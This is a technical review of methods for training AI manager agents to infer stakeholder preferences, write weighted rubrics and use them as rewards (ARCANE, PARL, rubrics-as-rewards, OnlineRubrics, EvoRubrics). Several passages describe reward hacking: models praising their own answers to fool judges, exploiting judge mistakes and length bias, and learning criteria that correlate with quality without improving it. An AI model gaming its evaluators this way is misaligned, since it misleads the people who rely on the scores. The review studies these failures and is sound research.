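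The function *σ* converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie. If the person's own text scores 0.1 higher than all five imitations, each term is about 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If it scores 0.1 higher than four of them but 0.1 lower than the fifth, the product falls to 0.07. A rubric therefore gets little credit unless it scores the person's own text above every imitation.

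One version, PARL-A, also multiplies the reward by the score of the person's own text, which favours criteria that fit that text well. PARL-B uses the comparison alone. Both reduce the reward if fewer than two criteria pass the filter.

Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. A text passes only if it meets every criterion in the person's rubric. The table compares PARL-A with the same 8-billion-parameter model before training. Coverage is the share of people with at least one criterion left after filtering.

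| Task | Rubric writer | Own texts that pass | Best imitation | Difference (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviews | Untrained | 93.1% | 93.0% | +0.1 | 49.1% |
| Reviews | PARL-A | 93.1% | 90.5% | +2.6 | 99.3% |
| Posts | Untrained | 89.2% | 89.9% | −0.7 | 75.0% |
| Posts | PARL-A | 84.8% | 77.0% | +7.8 | 99.9% |
| Headlines | Untrained | 80.4% | 81.6% | −1.2 | 66.9% |
| Headlines | PARL-A | 83.2% | 81.4% | +1.8 | 99.0% |

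The leads over the best imitation are consistent but small; PARL-B's were 0.3, 3.6 and 5.4 points. The rubrics did far better against a model with no knowledge of the person. Only 22–33% of that model's texts passed under PARL-A. The rubrics easily separate a person's writing from generic AI text, but separate it poorly from the text of a model that has learned to write like the person. A much larger untrained model, with 235 billion parameters, did little better than the small one at separating the two.

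On the reviews, the person's lead over the best imitation fell from 2.6 points to 1.1 without the filter and to 0.1 without the training. When the model saw none of the person's past texts, the best imitation passed more often than the person did. With two texts the person still had no lead, with five the lead was 0.2 points, and with eight it was 1.9.

Longer rubrics did not help. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model for producing more criteria, the average rose from 4.0 to 6.6 per person, but the best imitation then outscored the person's own reviews. In another test, they rewarded the model only for how well its criteria fitted the person's own text, and the criteria became so general that almost every review and headline passed, whoever had written it.

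Asking a judge to read the history and give one overall rating was an unreliable substitute. It worked reasonably well on reviews, but on Reddit posts the judge rated some generic outputs above what the person had written, and on headlines its ratings followed no clear pattern.

A manager using PARL would still have to find out which criteria matter most to the person, because PARL gives them all the same weight. The training also favours criteria that distinguish the person from the imitations. If the person cares a great deal about accuracy and the imitations are accurate too, a criterion for accuracy narrows the gap between the person's score and the imitations' scores, which lowers the reward. The finished rubric may therefore omit accuracy even if the person considers it essential.

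People's past writing also doesn't always reflect what they want now. The Amazon reviewer may join sentences loosely out of habit and be glad to have an assistant tidy them up. A company's old contracts may lack a penalty for late delivery because suppliers refused one, or because nobody thought of it. A rubric based on those contracts would treat the omission as normal.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, draw a related distinction between imitating how someone writes, which a model can do when writing on their behalf, and inferring what they need to know, which it has to do when answering their questions. Their experiments use a benchmark that pairs each question with the person's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. A manager agent usually has to do both. It can learn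 the owner's preferred wording from her old contracts, but it may not learn from them that she needs the parts within a week.

Past work may be most useful for suggesting questions. If none of the old contracts has a penalty for late delivery, the manager can point this out and ask whether the new contract should have one, rather than adding "has no penalty for late delivery" to the rubric.

### Corrections and edits

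A stakeholder who edits a draft gives the manager evidence about that particular task with little extra effort, since they would have made the changes anyway. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from such edits, and CIPHER, a method that works within it. In PRELUDE, the agent writes a draft, the user edits it, and the agent tries to reduce the amount of editing. CIPHER uses a language model to compare the draft with the edited version and describe the preference behind the changes in words, for example "short sentences and bullet points". For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the prompt. Since the preferences are in plain language, the user can read and correct them.

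The hard part is working out why the owner made the edit. If she changes a payment term from 60 days to 30, she may want faster payments in all her contracts, or she may be doing this one supplier a favour. A manager that adds a general criterion after one edit could get every later contract wrong. The manager can instead wait for the same change to appear again, as PARL's filter would, or ask the owner what she meant.

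The amount of editing is also a poor measure of importance. Changing one digit in a liability cap may matter more than rewriting the whole introduction. And the stakeholder may have left some text alone because they did not read it.

Corrections can reveal weights as well as criteria. Suppose that the manager delivers draft A of the supplier contract and the owner asks for draft B instead. B scores 0.3 higher than A on low cost, but 0.3 lower on both compliance and speed. If her preferences follow a weighted sum, she can prefer B only if

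0.3 *w*(cost) > 0.3 *w*(compliance) + 0.3 *w*(speed)

Because the weights sum to 1, low cost must carry more than half of the total. The owner's one choice therefore rules out every rubric in which compliance and speed together matter as much as cost. This conclusion holds only if she agrees with the verifier scores and no missing criterion explains her choice. For example, she may prefer B because she knows the supplier will never sign A.

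The stakeholder can also correct the rubric directly. Masters and colleagues designed ARCANE so that people can inspect the rubric's criteria and weights and change or override them without retraining the manager or the workers. This removes the guesswork about what an edit means, but the stakeholder has to think in criteria and weights, and many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft.

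People often discover what they want by looking at results. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites earlier work on tools for writing evaluation criteria, in which users revised their criteria as they inspected outputs. ARCANE relies on a single consultation at the start, and this finding is an argument against doing so. A manager could show the stakeholder an early draft and ask again, even if their priorities have not changed.

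### Simulated stakeholders

Many of these methods have been tested mainly on simulated stakeholders. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the edits. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) tested a system that chooses questions and updates its estimate of an investor's preferences. The investors were simulated, with different personas. Within the first few exchanges, GUIDE recommended better portfolios than earlier methods and systems that relied on a language model alone.

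Simulation lets researchers measure things they cannot observe in people. Because they wrote down the stakeholder's true utility, they can calculate exactly how much a bad recommendation lowers it. They can also give the same stakeholder to several managers, and the stakeholder won't remember the last conversation or get tired. Masters and colleagues could score worker outputs on 44 new tasks against the gold rubrics without asking a client about each one.

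These advantages also make a simulated stakeholder easier to serve than a person. The language model answers from a complete rubric that already settles every criterion, so it will not state a rule about email addresses and then break it. Even the burden of a question in ARCANE is estimated by a language model, based on how hard the question would be. A manager could learn to ask questions that work well on such a stakeholder but confuse or bore a real client. A real client who shares the manager with others may also have a reason to exaggerate.

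Direct evidence on how closely simulations match people is mixed. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 short descriptions of imaginary people and had it answer as they would. It simulated participants well on choosing articles and checking email addresses, but not on judging whether stealing bread was acceptable. They concluded that such personas could not yet replace human participants. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a simulation validated on one kind of preference may fail on another.

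In one experiment in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, played three stakeholders at an outpatient clinic: the staff members responsible for patient intake, care and scheduling. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. At first, the ratings differed between roles and changed with conditions in the clinic. Three rounds of discussion between the agents could erase or even reverse the differences between roles. A formula that moved each rating part of the way towards the average preserved these differences.

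This is a serious problem for a manager that simulates a company's counsel, finance department and product team, because the simulated stakeholders might agree on one set of weights after a discussion even though the real ones would not. Boresta and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of language-model agents converged more strongly than groups of people did.

In a second experiment, simulated patients, physicians and operations staff chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The plans differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The choices depended largely on which plan came first. Taking the plans' details into account predicted new choices better than the order alone in only two of the six combinations of model and role tested.

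Boresta and colleagues checked whether the simulated preferences were consistent and sensitive to context, without comparing them with those of real patients or staff. A simulation could pass all their checks and still have different preferences from the people it represents. But the checks are easy to run, so a researcher can use them before asking real people to compare drafts. For example, the researcher can present each pair of drafts to the simulation in both orders, and discard the simulation if its preferred draft keeps changing.

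## Training a manager agent to write rubrics for workers

After consulting the stakeholder, the manager has to turn the answers into a rubric that leads a worker to produce good work. A general-purpose language model can write a plausible rubric, but it gets no feedback on whether the rubric led to a good contract. ARCANE (short for *Adaptive Rubric-based Control of Agents via Natural-language Exchange*) provides this feedback during training. The manager writes several rubrics for one task, a worker follows each one, and the training algorithm makes the manager more likely to write the rubrics that led to better outputs.

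Training one model to direct another predates ARCANE. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a small "advisor" model that writes guidance for each input, which a closed model reads before answering. The quality of the answer determines the advisor's reward, so the method needs only ordinary API access to the closed model. In ARCANE, the guidance is a weighted rubric that the stakeholder can inspect and the manager can reuse to choose among drafts.

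### Two levels of choice

Masters and colleagues treat the manager's job as a *bilevel optimisation problem*, in which one party's choice sets the problem that another party then solves. For a task *x*, the manager writes a rubric *R*, the worker responds with an output *y*, and the stakeholder's true utility *U\** judges that output. The manager's policy π(M) gives the probability of each rubric it might write, and training looks for the policy that achieves

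max E[*U\**(*y* | *x*)], with *R* ~ π(M)(· | *x*) and *y* ~ π(W)(· | *x*, *R*)

where E is the average over tasks, rubrics and outputs. The worker's policy, π(W), stays fixed.

Since the stakeholder judges the output and not the rubric, the best rubric depends partly on the worker. If a worker tends to omit signature blocks from contracts, a rubric that overweights them may lead to better contracts than an accurate one. But the same rubric could mislead the manager when it compares the finished drafts, because ARCANE uses one rubric for both jobs.

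When the manager compares finished drafts, only the order of the proxy scores matters, so a rubric can get every total badly wrong without harming the stakeholder. If a rubric scored the three supplier contracts 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20 instead of counsel's true 0.78, 0.60 and 0.50, the manager would still keep draft A. Masters and colleagues define the "utility gap" as the average squared difference between the proxy score and the true utility, so it can be large even when the manager chooses well.

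A ranking of drafts is not enough for choosing between rubrics before the work begins, because a worker's output varies. Suppose one rubric reliably leads to a draft with a utility of 0.6, and another leads to 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability. The reliable rubric has the higher average utility, 0.60 compared with 0.55. Squaring every utility leaves the order of the drafts unchanged but gives the risky rubric the higher average, 0.425 compared with 0.36. Training therefore requires information about how much better one output is than another, which a stakeholder who only ranks drafts does not supply.

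### Imitation, then trial and error

The manager in the experiments is Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Training keeps these fixed and adjusts about 94 million added parameters, so it fits on a single GPU.

In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the manager learns by imitation. A large reasoning model plays the stakeholder and produces synthetic dialogues that lead to a reference rubric. The manager learns to predict the text of these dialogues and rubrics, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After one pass through the data, it can consult a stakeholder and write a rubric in the right format, but it has not yet learned which rubrics lead to good work.

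The second stage uses *group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each training task:

1. The manager consults the simulated stakeholder.
2. It writes *K* different rubrics from that one consultation. In the experiments, *K* is 4.
3. A worker produces one output for each rubric.
4. The gold rubric, which stands in for the true utility, scores each output. The algorithm subtracts small penalties for the burden of the questions and for the time and money that checking takes.
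5. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group, then makes the better rubrics more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the last step produces an *advantage* for each rubric:

*A*ₖ = (*r*ₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In this invented example, the owner of the small company from the previous section weights the criteria as counsel did, with compliance first. The manager writes four rubrics, and the workers respond with the three earlier drafts and a new one. The penalties are about as large as ARCANE's settings allow.

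| Emphasis of the rubric | True utility | Question penalty | Checking penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compliance | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.75 | +1.37 |
| Equal weights | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| Low cost | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.35 |
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −1.37 |

The average reward is 0.615 and the standard deviation is 0.099. The compliance rubric's reward is (0.75 − 0.615) / 0.099 = 1.37 standard deviations above the average, so the algorithm raises that rubric's probability most. The rubric with equal weights also beat the average, but by less, so its probability rises less. If all four outputs had earned the same reward, the algorithm would not have reinforced any of them.

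The question penalty does not change the advantages here, because all four rubrics come from the same consultation and the penalty lowers every reward and the average by 0.02. The algorithm also updates the manager only on the text of the rubrics, not on the questions. As Masters and colleagues describe the procedure, the reinforcement stage therefore does not directly train the manager to ask fewer or better questions. The question penalty can still affect which tasks the manager practises, because the algorithm repeats those with the lowest average reward. The checking penalty varies within a group, so it can steer the manager towards rubrics that are quicker to check.

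### How far each update can go

A large update based on four outputs could damage the manager, so the algorithm limits how far it moves. GSPO measures the movement with a ratio for the whole rubric:

*s*ₖ = (new probability of *R*ₖ / old probability of *R*ₖ)^(1/length of *R*ₖ)

The exponent turns the change in the whole rubric's probability into an average change per token. Once *s*ₖ leaves a fixed range around 1, the algorithm stops moving that rubric's probability further in the same direction. GRPO, an older algorithm, computes a separate ratio for every token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that these single-token ratios add noise that builds up over long texts and can make training collapse. A single ratio for the whole text suits a rubric because the rubric is also rewarded as a whole.

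ARCANE sets the range at 0.2, which is far wider than the range Zheng and colleagues use for GSPO. They let the ratio rise by 0.0004 or fall by 0.0003, and note that older algorithms need ranges of a different order of magnitude. ARCANE's setting is typical of those older algorithms. For a rubric of 200 tokens, which is about the usual length, the GSPO setting lets the probability of the whole rubric rise by around 8% before the limit applies. With a range of 0.2, it could rise by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵. The limit would hardly ever apply, so nearly all the restraint must come from a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first stage produced.

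### Using the rubric

After training, the manager's parameters stay fixed too. For each new task, it writes a rubric that is used to prompt the worker and to guide best-of-N selection. Masters and colleagues also suggest resampling outputs in proportion to their scores, or scoring partial outputs and extending the most promising ones, but they tested only prompting and best-of-N selection.

The stakeholder can edit the rubric at any point. If the stakeholder changes only the weights, the manager can reuse the existing verifier scores. For example, switching from counsel's weights to the product team's raises draft C's score from 0.50 to 0.86 and makes it the winner. If the stakeholder adds a criterion, the verifier has to check every draft again. In either case, the manager may need to order new drafts, because the workers wrote the existing ones for the old rubric and perhaps none of them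 is good by the new one.

### A theorem about learned scores

ARCANE's appendix contains a *calibration theorem* about a model that learns to score outputs from a stakeholder's judgments. These can be ratings of single outputs, choices between two, or picks from a longer list. The scorer that minimises the expected training loss will rank outputs in the same order as the true utility if three conditions hold:

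- **Same source.** The outputs in training come from the same process as the outputs that the scorer will later rank.
- **Enough flexibility.** The scorer can represent the quantity behind the judgments, such as the probability that the stakeholder prefers one draft to another.
- **A strictly proper loss.** The average loss is lowest only when the scorer predicts that quantity exactly. Squared error has this property for ratings, because predicting the average rating gives the lowest average error.

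In the proof, the third condition makes the true quantity the single best prediction in each case, and the second ensures that a single scorer can make all of these predictions. Any scorer with the lowest possible loss must therefore predict the true quantity almost everywhere, and the formulas that connect scores to predictions preserve the order.

The guarantee covers only outputs like those sampled in training. If the company replaces its worker model or changes how it samples drafts, the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of an expected loss, which 175 training tasks can only approximate. And a weighted sum fails the second condition whenever the stakeholder has a requirement that nothing else can offset.

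More importantly, ARCANE does not train its manager with such a loss. It rewards a rubric based on the one output that a worker produces when prompted with it. The reward does not compare the rubric's scores with the true utilities of several outputs, so a rubric with badly chosen weights can still receive a high reward if the worker happens to write a good draft. Masters and colleagues treat the theorem and the manager's training separately. The theorem gives reason to think that different kinds of feedback can reveal the same preferences, but it does not guarantee that the trained manager's rubrics will rank drafts correctly.

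### Results on 44 test tasks

The experiments use 175 of the GDPval tasks for training and 44 for testing. The worker has 40 tools for handling spreadsheets, documents, charts and other files, but no network access. On each test task, the manager chooses one of *N* outputs, which is scored against the gold rubric. The table gives the average of these scores.

| Source of the rubric | N = 1 | N = 8 |
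|---|---:|---:|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Supervised manager | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement-trained manager | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With one output (*N* = 1), the rubric can help only as a prompt. In this setting, the reinforcement-trained manager's rubric improved on no rubric by 0.04, a third of the gold rubric's 0.12 improvement. With eight outputs, the improvement grew to 0.16, about 70% of the gold rubric's. Most of the benefit appeared only when the manager could choose among several outputs.

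The manager without a rubric is a weak baseline. It picked an output by its own judgment, and having eight to choose from did not help. It also never spoke to the stakeholder, so the 0.16 difference combines the effect of the rubric with the effect of knowing more about what the stakeholder wanted. A worker given the stakeholder's answers but no rubric might have recovered part of the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

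Comparing the two trained managers is fairer because both held a consultation. With eight outputs, the reinforcement-trained manager did better than the other on 22 tasks, worse on 19 and equally well on 3. Its gains were larger than its losses, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which uses the size of the differences as well as their direction, gave *p* = 0.018.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Masters and colleagues report unrounded averages of 0.746 and 0.682, a difference of 0.064, but an average improvement per task of 0.044. Over the same 44 tasks, the 0.064 and the 0.044 have to be equal. Masters and colleagues also used only one random seed, so a second training run could have produced a different improvement.

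The way scores rise with *N* is also puzzling. Each doubling of *N* added roughly 0.03 to 0.04 with both the learned and gold rubrics, which Masters and colleagues take as a sign that the learned rubrics approximate the true scoring function. An imperfect ranking should normally gain less from extra drafts than a perfect one. However, their appendix describes the main measure as the highest *true* score among the outputs, while the main text describes selection by the learned rubric. If the appendix is right, the curves could be parallel even with a useless ranking. The flat result without a rubric suggests that the main text is right at least for that row, because the best of eight varied drafts would normally score above a single one.

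### Ranking agreement

The earlier scores for ranking agreement use a measure called NDCG. They were 0.80 without a consultation and, with one, 0.81 for the supervised manager and 0.87 for the reinforcement-trained manager. NDCG adds up the true utilities of the eight outputs, giving less weight to those the learned rubric ranks lower, and divides this sum by what it would be if the outputs were ranked perfectly.

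These NDCG scores are hard to interpret because a poor ranking can also score high. Suppose that eight drafts have true utilities of 0.45, 0.50 and so on up to 0.80. A random order would score 0.94 on average, and the exact reverse of the right order would score 0.87. The drafts in the experiment must have varied more than this, since some of the averages are even lower, but Masters and colleagues do not report what a random order would have scored on them. Each manager also ranked outputs that workers had produced from its own rubrics, so a difference in NDCG between managers could partly reflect how much those outputs varied.

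Progress on other measures was modest. Reinforcement training improved the choice of the top three outputs by 8.3%, but the number of swaps needed among the top outputs fell only from 2.20 to 2.13 per task. No manager ever identified the top three perfectly.

Results also differed by type of work. Ranking agreement rose by 12.5% on legal and compliance tasks and by 11.5% on content and communication. It barely changed on data analysis (up 1.9%) and fell by 8.1% on operational tasks. Masters and colleagues suggest that reinforcement training helps most where quality is subjective and has many parts. That is plausible, but the 44 test tasks covered at least four domains, so a few tasks could account for any of these changes.

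The learned rubrics were about as compact as the gold ones, with around 12 criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each. In a task about assigning tables to vendors at an event, an annotator wrote that no table number should go to more than one vendor. The manager's version was "Detects duplicate table assignments; each table ID unique across vendors." Such criteria are easy enough to read, but the study did not test whether stakeholders could find or correct mistakes in a rubric.

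### What stands in for the stakeholder

The "true" utility in all of these results is another rubric, which the simulated stakeholder already has, so the results show only that the manager can partly reconstruct it. The same kind of language-model judge also gave the rewards in training and the scores in testing, so the manager may have learned some of the judge's scoring tendencies along with the annotators' standards.

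The experiments use one worker model at a time and one consultation before the work starts, so they do not test whether a manager can divide a rubric among several workers whose tasks depend on one another. That is a large part of a manager agent's job. Masters and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also point out that nothing in the training prevents the manager from learning criteria, such as a long appendix, that tend to accompany good work without making it better.

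It is unclear which model served as the worker. The main text states that every condition used the same worker, and the appendices name GPT-5 for all reported experiments, but the discussion of limitations describes the worker in the no-rubric condition as Qwen-3. If the workers differed, the comparison with no rubric would partly measure the difference between the two models.

### Later work on learned rubrics

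*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) gives some reason to train managers to write rubrics. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looks more impressive, for example because it is longer or better formatted. LLM judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better response in about 58% of pairs. With rubrics written by human experts, they were right 27 percentage points more often, and extra computation did not close the gap. The models tended to miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

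Imitation alone can sometimes teach a model to write useful rubrics. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned from 19,000 rubrics produced with a larger model's help. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised its writing using the small model's criteria, it scored 0.864, versus 0.838 with human-curated rubrics. The criteria also helped several other writing models, which is encouraging for a company that may have to replace its worker. However, these rubrics are based on a written request and don't include any stakeholder's private preferences.

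Several later systems reward a rubric directly for ranking outputs correctly, which ARCANE does not do. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-ReAct*, train a model to write a short rubric for each step of a research agent's work. Language-model judges from different developers rank four possible next actions, and the rubric earns

(*ρ* + 1) / 2

where *ρ* is the rank correlation between the rubric's order and the judges' combined order. A perfect match earns 1 and a reversed order earns 0. Swapping two neighbours gives *ρ* = 0.8 and a reward of 0.9. The finished rubric guides an agent whose own parameters do not change, and it improved research reports on two benchmarks. Kang and colleagues found that untrained rubrics could mislead the agent and make its work worse.

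A rubric can separate two outputs for the wrong reasons. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a rubric earns a reward of 1 if it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, and 0 otherwise. If people preferred the longer of two contracts, a rubric that favours length would earn the full reward. The paper treats fidelity to the task as a different goal and measures it separately.

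The SERA system in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a parent agent write a rubric for each subtask before a child agent begins, so that the parent cannot fit the criteria to the result. Training penalises the rubric unless it scores each verified success above each failure by a set margin. In one experiment, adding a reward for spreading the scores widely, regardless of their order, lowered the success rate from 74.8% to 65.8%.

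In SERA, the parent and child are the same model, so training the rubric writer also changes the worker. The effect of using rubrics to select between attempts is easier to isolate. On a set of text-based coordination tasks, choosing the better of two attempts at each subtask raised the trained system's success rate from 65.1% to 67.5%. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation across runs without selection, which was 3.5 points. The untrained model gained nothing from selecting with its own rubrics.

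In software, tests can judge outputs instead of another rubric. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a codebase and write a checklist for choosing among proposed fixes. On SWE-Bench Verified, where tests decide whether a fix works, this method solved 54.2% of the problems with one coding model. It beat the strongest alternative by at least 3.5 points. The agent needed to explore the codebase first to write specific, unambiguous criteria. These results are better evidence that agent-written rubrics can pick good outputs, although whether a program works depends much less on personal taste than whether a contract suits its owner.

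*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most direct test with real people. Thirty participants each completed 20 tasks with an agent, either writing abstracts for research papers or designing charts. They could send messages, edit the draft, change the agent's plan or correct the rubric, and a language model revised the rubric after each round.

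Rubrics that a language model wrote from the instructions alone gave the agent's first drafts average scores of 98.3% for abstracts and 88.7% for charts. People then revised those drafts, and under the final rubrics the first drafts scored 82.3% and 66.4%. Part of this drop was inevitable because the final rubrics reflect people's changes to those drafts. But a manager relying on the initial rubrics would have rated the abstracts as almost finished.

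The same study suggests that a consultation limited to questions and answers misses a lot about a person's preferences. Wang and colleagues gave an agent notes from a person's earlier sessions and scored its unaided first drafts. For charts, the score rose from 66.4% to 68.0% when the notes came only from the person's messages, and to 75.6% when they also drew on edits and other actions. For abstracts, it rose from 80.8% to 81.9% and 84.9%, respectively. Roughly 70% of each person's criteria also appeared in most other people's rubrics for the same task, so a manager can guess many of them in advance. The rest varied between people; for example, one writer liked numbered points and another avoided them.

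## Using rubrics as rewards when training workers

ARCANE does not change the worker's parameters. A company that runs a model with downloadable parameters can also train the worker, using the rubric's scores as the reward, until it writes good drafts without seeing the rubric. The company then no longer has to pay for eight drafts to keep one. However, training reinforces whatever scores well, including drafts that score well only because the rubric or the judge is wrong.

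### From score to reward

Many later studies build on the design that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each prompt, the model in training writes 16 answers. A judge checks every answer against each criterion, and the reward is

*r* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it does not. This is the proxy score again, with the division making the weights sum to 1. The GRPO algorithm then computes each answer's advantage from the group's average and standard deviation, as ARCANE does for rubrics.

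A language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In an invented example, a worker writes four supplier contracts.

| Draft | Caps liability (1.0) | Delivery date (0.7) | Summary (0.3) | No undefined terms (0.9) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
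| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.90 | +1.27 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.69 | +0.22 |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.66 | +0.04 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.34 | −1.53 |

The update strongly favours draft 1, barely changes the probability of draft 3, and makes draft 4 much less likely.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. The method that worked best had the judge use the rubric to give each response one overall rating. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one generic rubric for every prompt did worse because it missed what each prompt required.

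Another experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model could write rubrics as well as people could, but only when it had a good answer to work from. A manager agent has to get that kind of information from the consultation.

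GPT-4o-mini gave the training rewards and also scored the finished models, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the models learning to exploit that judge's mistakes. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy, since its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

### Why fixed rubrics wear out

If every answer in a group meets a criterion, the criterion raises all the rewards and their average by the same amount, so it has no effect on the advantages. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *EvoRubrics* that almost no answer meets a demanding rubric early in training, but almost every answer does later. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the reward rises at a rate proportional to its standard deviation within a group. Progress therefore slows as the answers converge.

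Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies whatever differences remain. Suppose all four contract drafts now meet the three heavier criteria, but only two have a summary. Those two get a reward of 1.00 and an advantage of +1, while the other two get a reward of 0.90 and an advantage of −1. The summary criterion therefore determines the whole update, though it has only a tenth of the total weight.

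The worker may develop faults that the rubric doesn't list. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own answers, for instance by announcing that the advice that follows is the most relevant. This can fool a judge checking for relevance. A rubric can also fail to reward useful additions. If a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide requires only a mention of limewater turning milky, an answer gets full marks whether it adds a helpful remark or an irrelevant one.

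Rezaei and colleagues derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. They assume that the true utility is a weighted sum of criteria and that the rubric has the right weights for those it lists. The difference between the ideal update and the actual one is then at most

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] · Σ |*w*ᵢ|, summed over the unlisted criteria

The first factor measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. The second is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. The result doesn't guarantee this for a new criterion that the stakeholder doesn't care about.

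### New criteria from comparisons

The method that Rezaei and colleagues propose, OnlineRubrics, looks for missing criteria while training is under way. At each step:

1. The current model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or the model from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria with weights.
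3. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the current model's answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The table shows the model's score on human-written rubrics for new prompts and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with another model's. The last column gives the win rate corrected for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

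| Training reward | Rubric score | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| With criteria from comparisons | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The last row uses the model from the previous step as the control. Comparing pairs of answers beat examining single answers by a wide margin on the ordinary win rate, but by much less on the other two measures.

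The last column, which corrects the win rate for length, is the most informative. Fixed rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points, but none of that gain remained after the correction. OnlineRubrics achieved a small but real improvement in the corrected rate. In a separate run on expert science and mathematics problems, using OnlineRubrics instead of fixed human-written rubrics raised the rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5 and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%.

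### Revising the rubric during training

Three methods from 2026 revise rubrics in different ways: EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues; the almost identically named *EvoRubric*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues; and *RARE*, by Tian, Xu and colleagues. The gains below come from different tasks and scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Writer of new criteria | What stays fixed | Gain over fixed rubrics |
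|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | o3-mini | Original criteria and judge | 2.2 and 2.3 points on human-written rubrics |
| Ding and colleagues | A model trained alongside the worker | Reference rubric and judge | Higher scores across several benchmarks |
| Guan and colleagues | The worker itself | Original rubric, validity checker and judge | 3.4 points (8B model), 2.1 points (14B model) |
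| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Judge and all criteria that some answer still fails | 3.8 points |

**EvoRubrics** trains a worker and a rubric writer against each other. For each prompt, the worker writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A judge scores every answer under every rubric, and the worker's reward for each answer is that answer's average score. The rubric writer gets a higher reward if its rubric spreads the answers' scores widely, has criteria with distinct meanings, and resembles a prepared reference rubric. Its reward is also higher if the worker can use the rubric to revise its answers to score higher under the reference rubric.

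Ding and colleagues report that the method works to some extent even without a reference rubric. But in that version, the writer's reward includes no measure of what a stakeholder wants. The writer could earn a high reward for a criterion about the number of headings because the answers differ in this and the worker can easily add more.

In **EvoRubric**, one model writes both the answers and the new criteria. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are mistaken, unsupported or redundant. The model also gets a higher reward for its rubric writing when a rubric scores the answers in a similar pattern to the other rubrics it wrote for the same prompt. The original rubric counts towards the worker's reward throughout.

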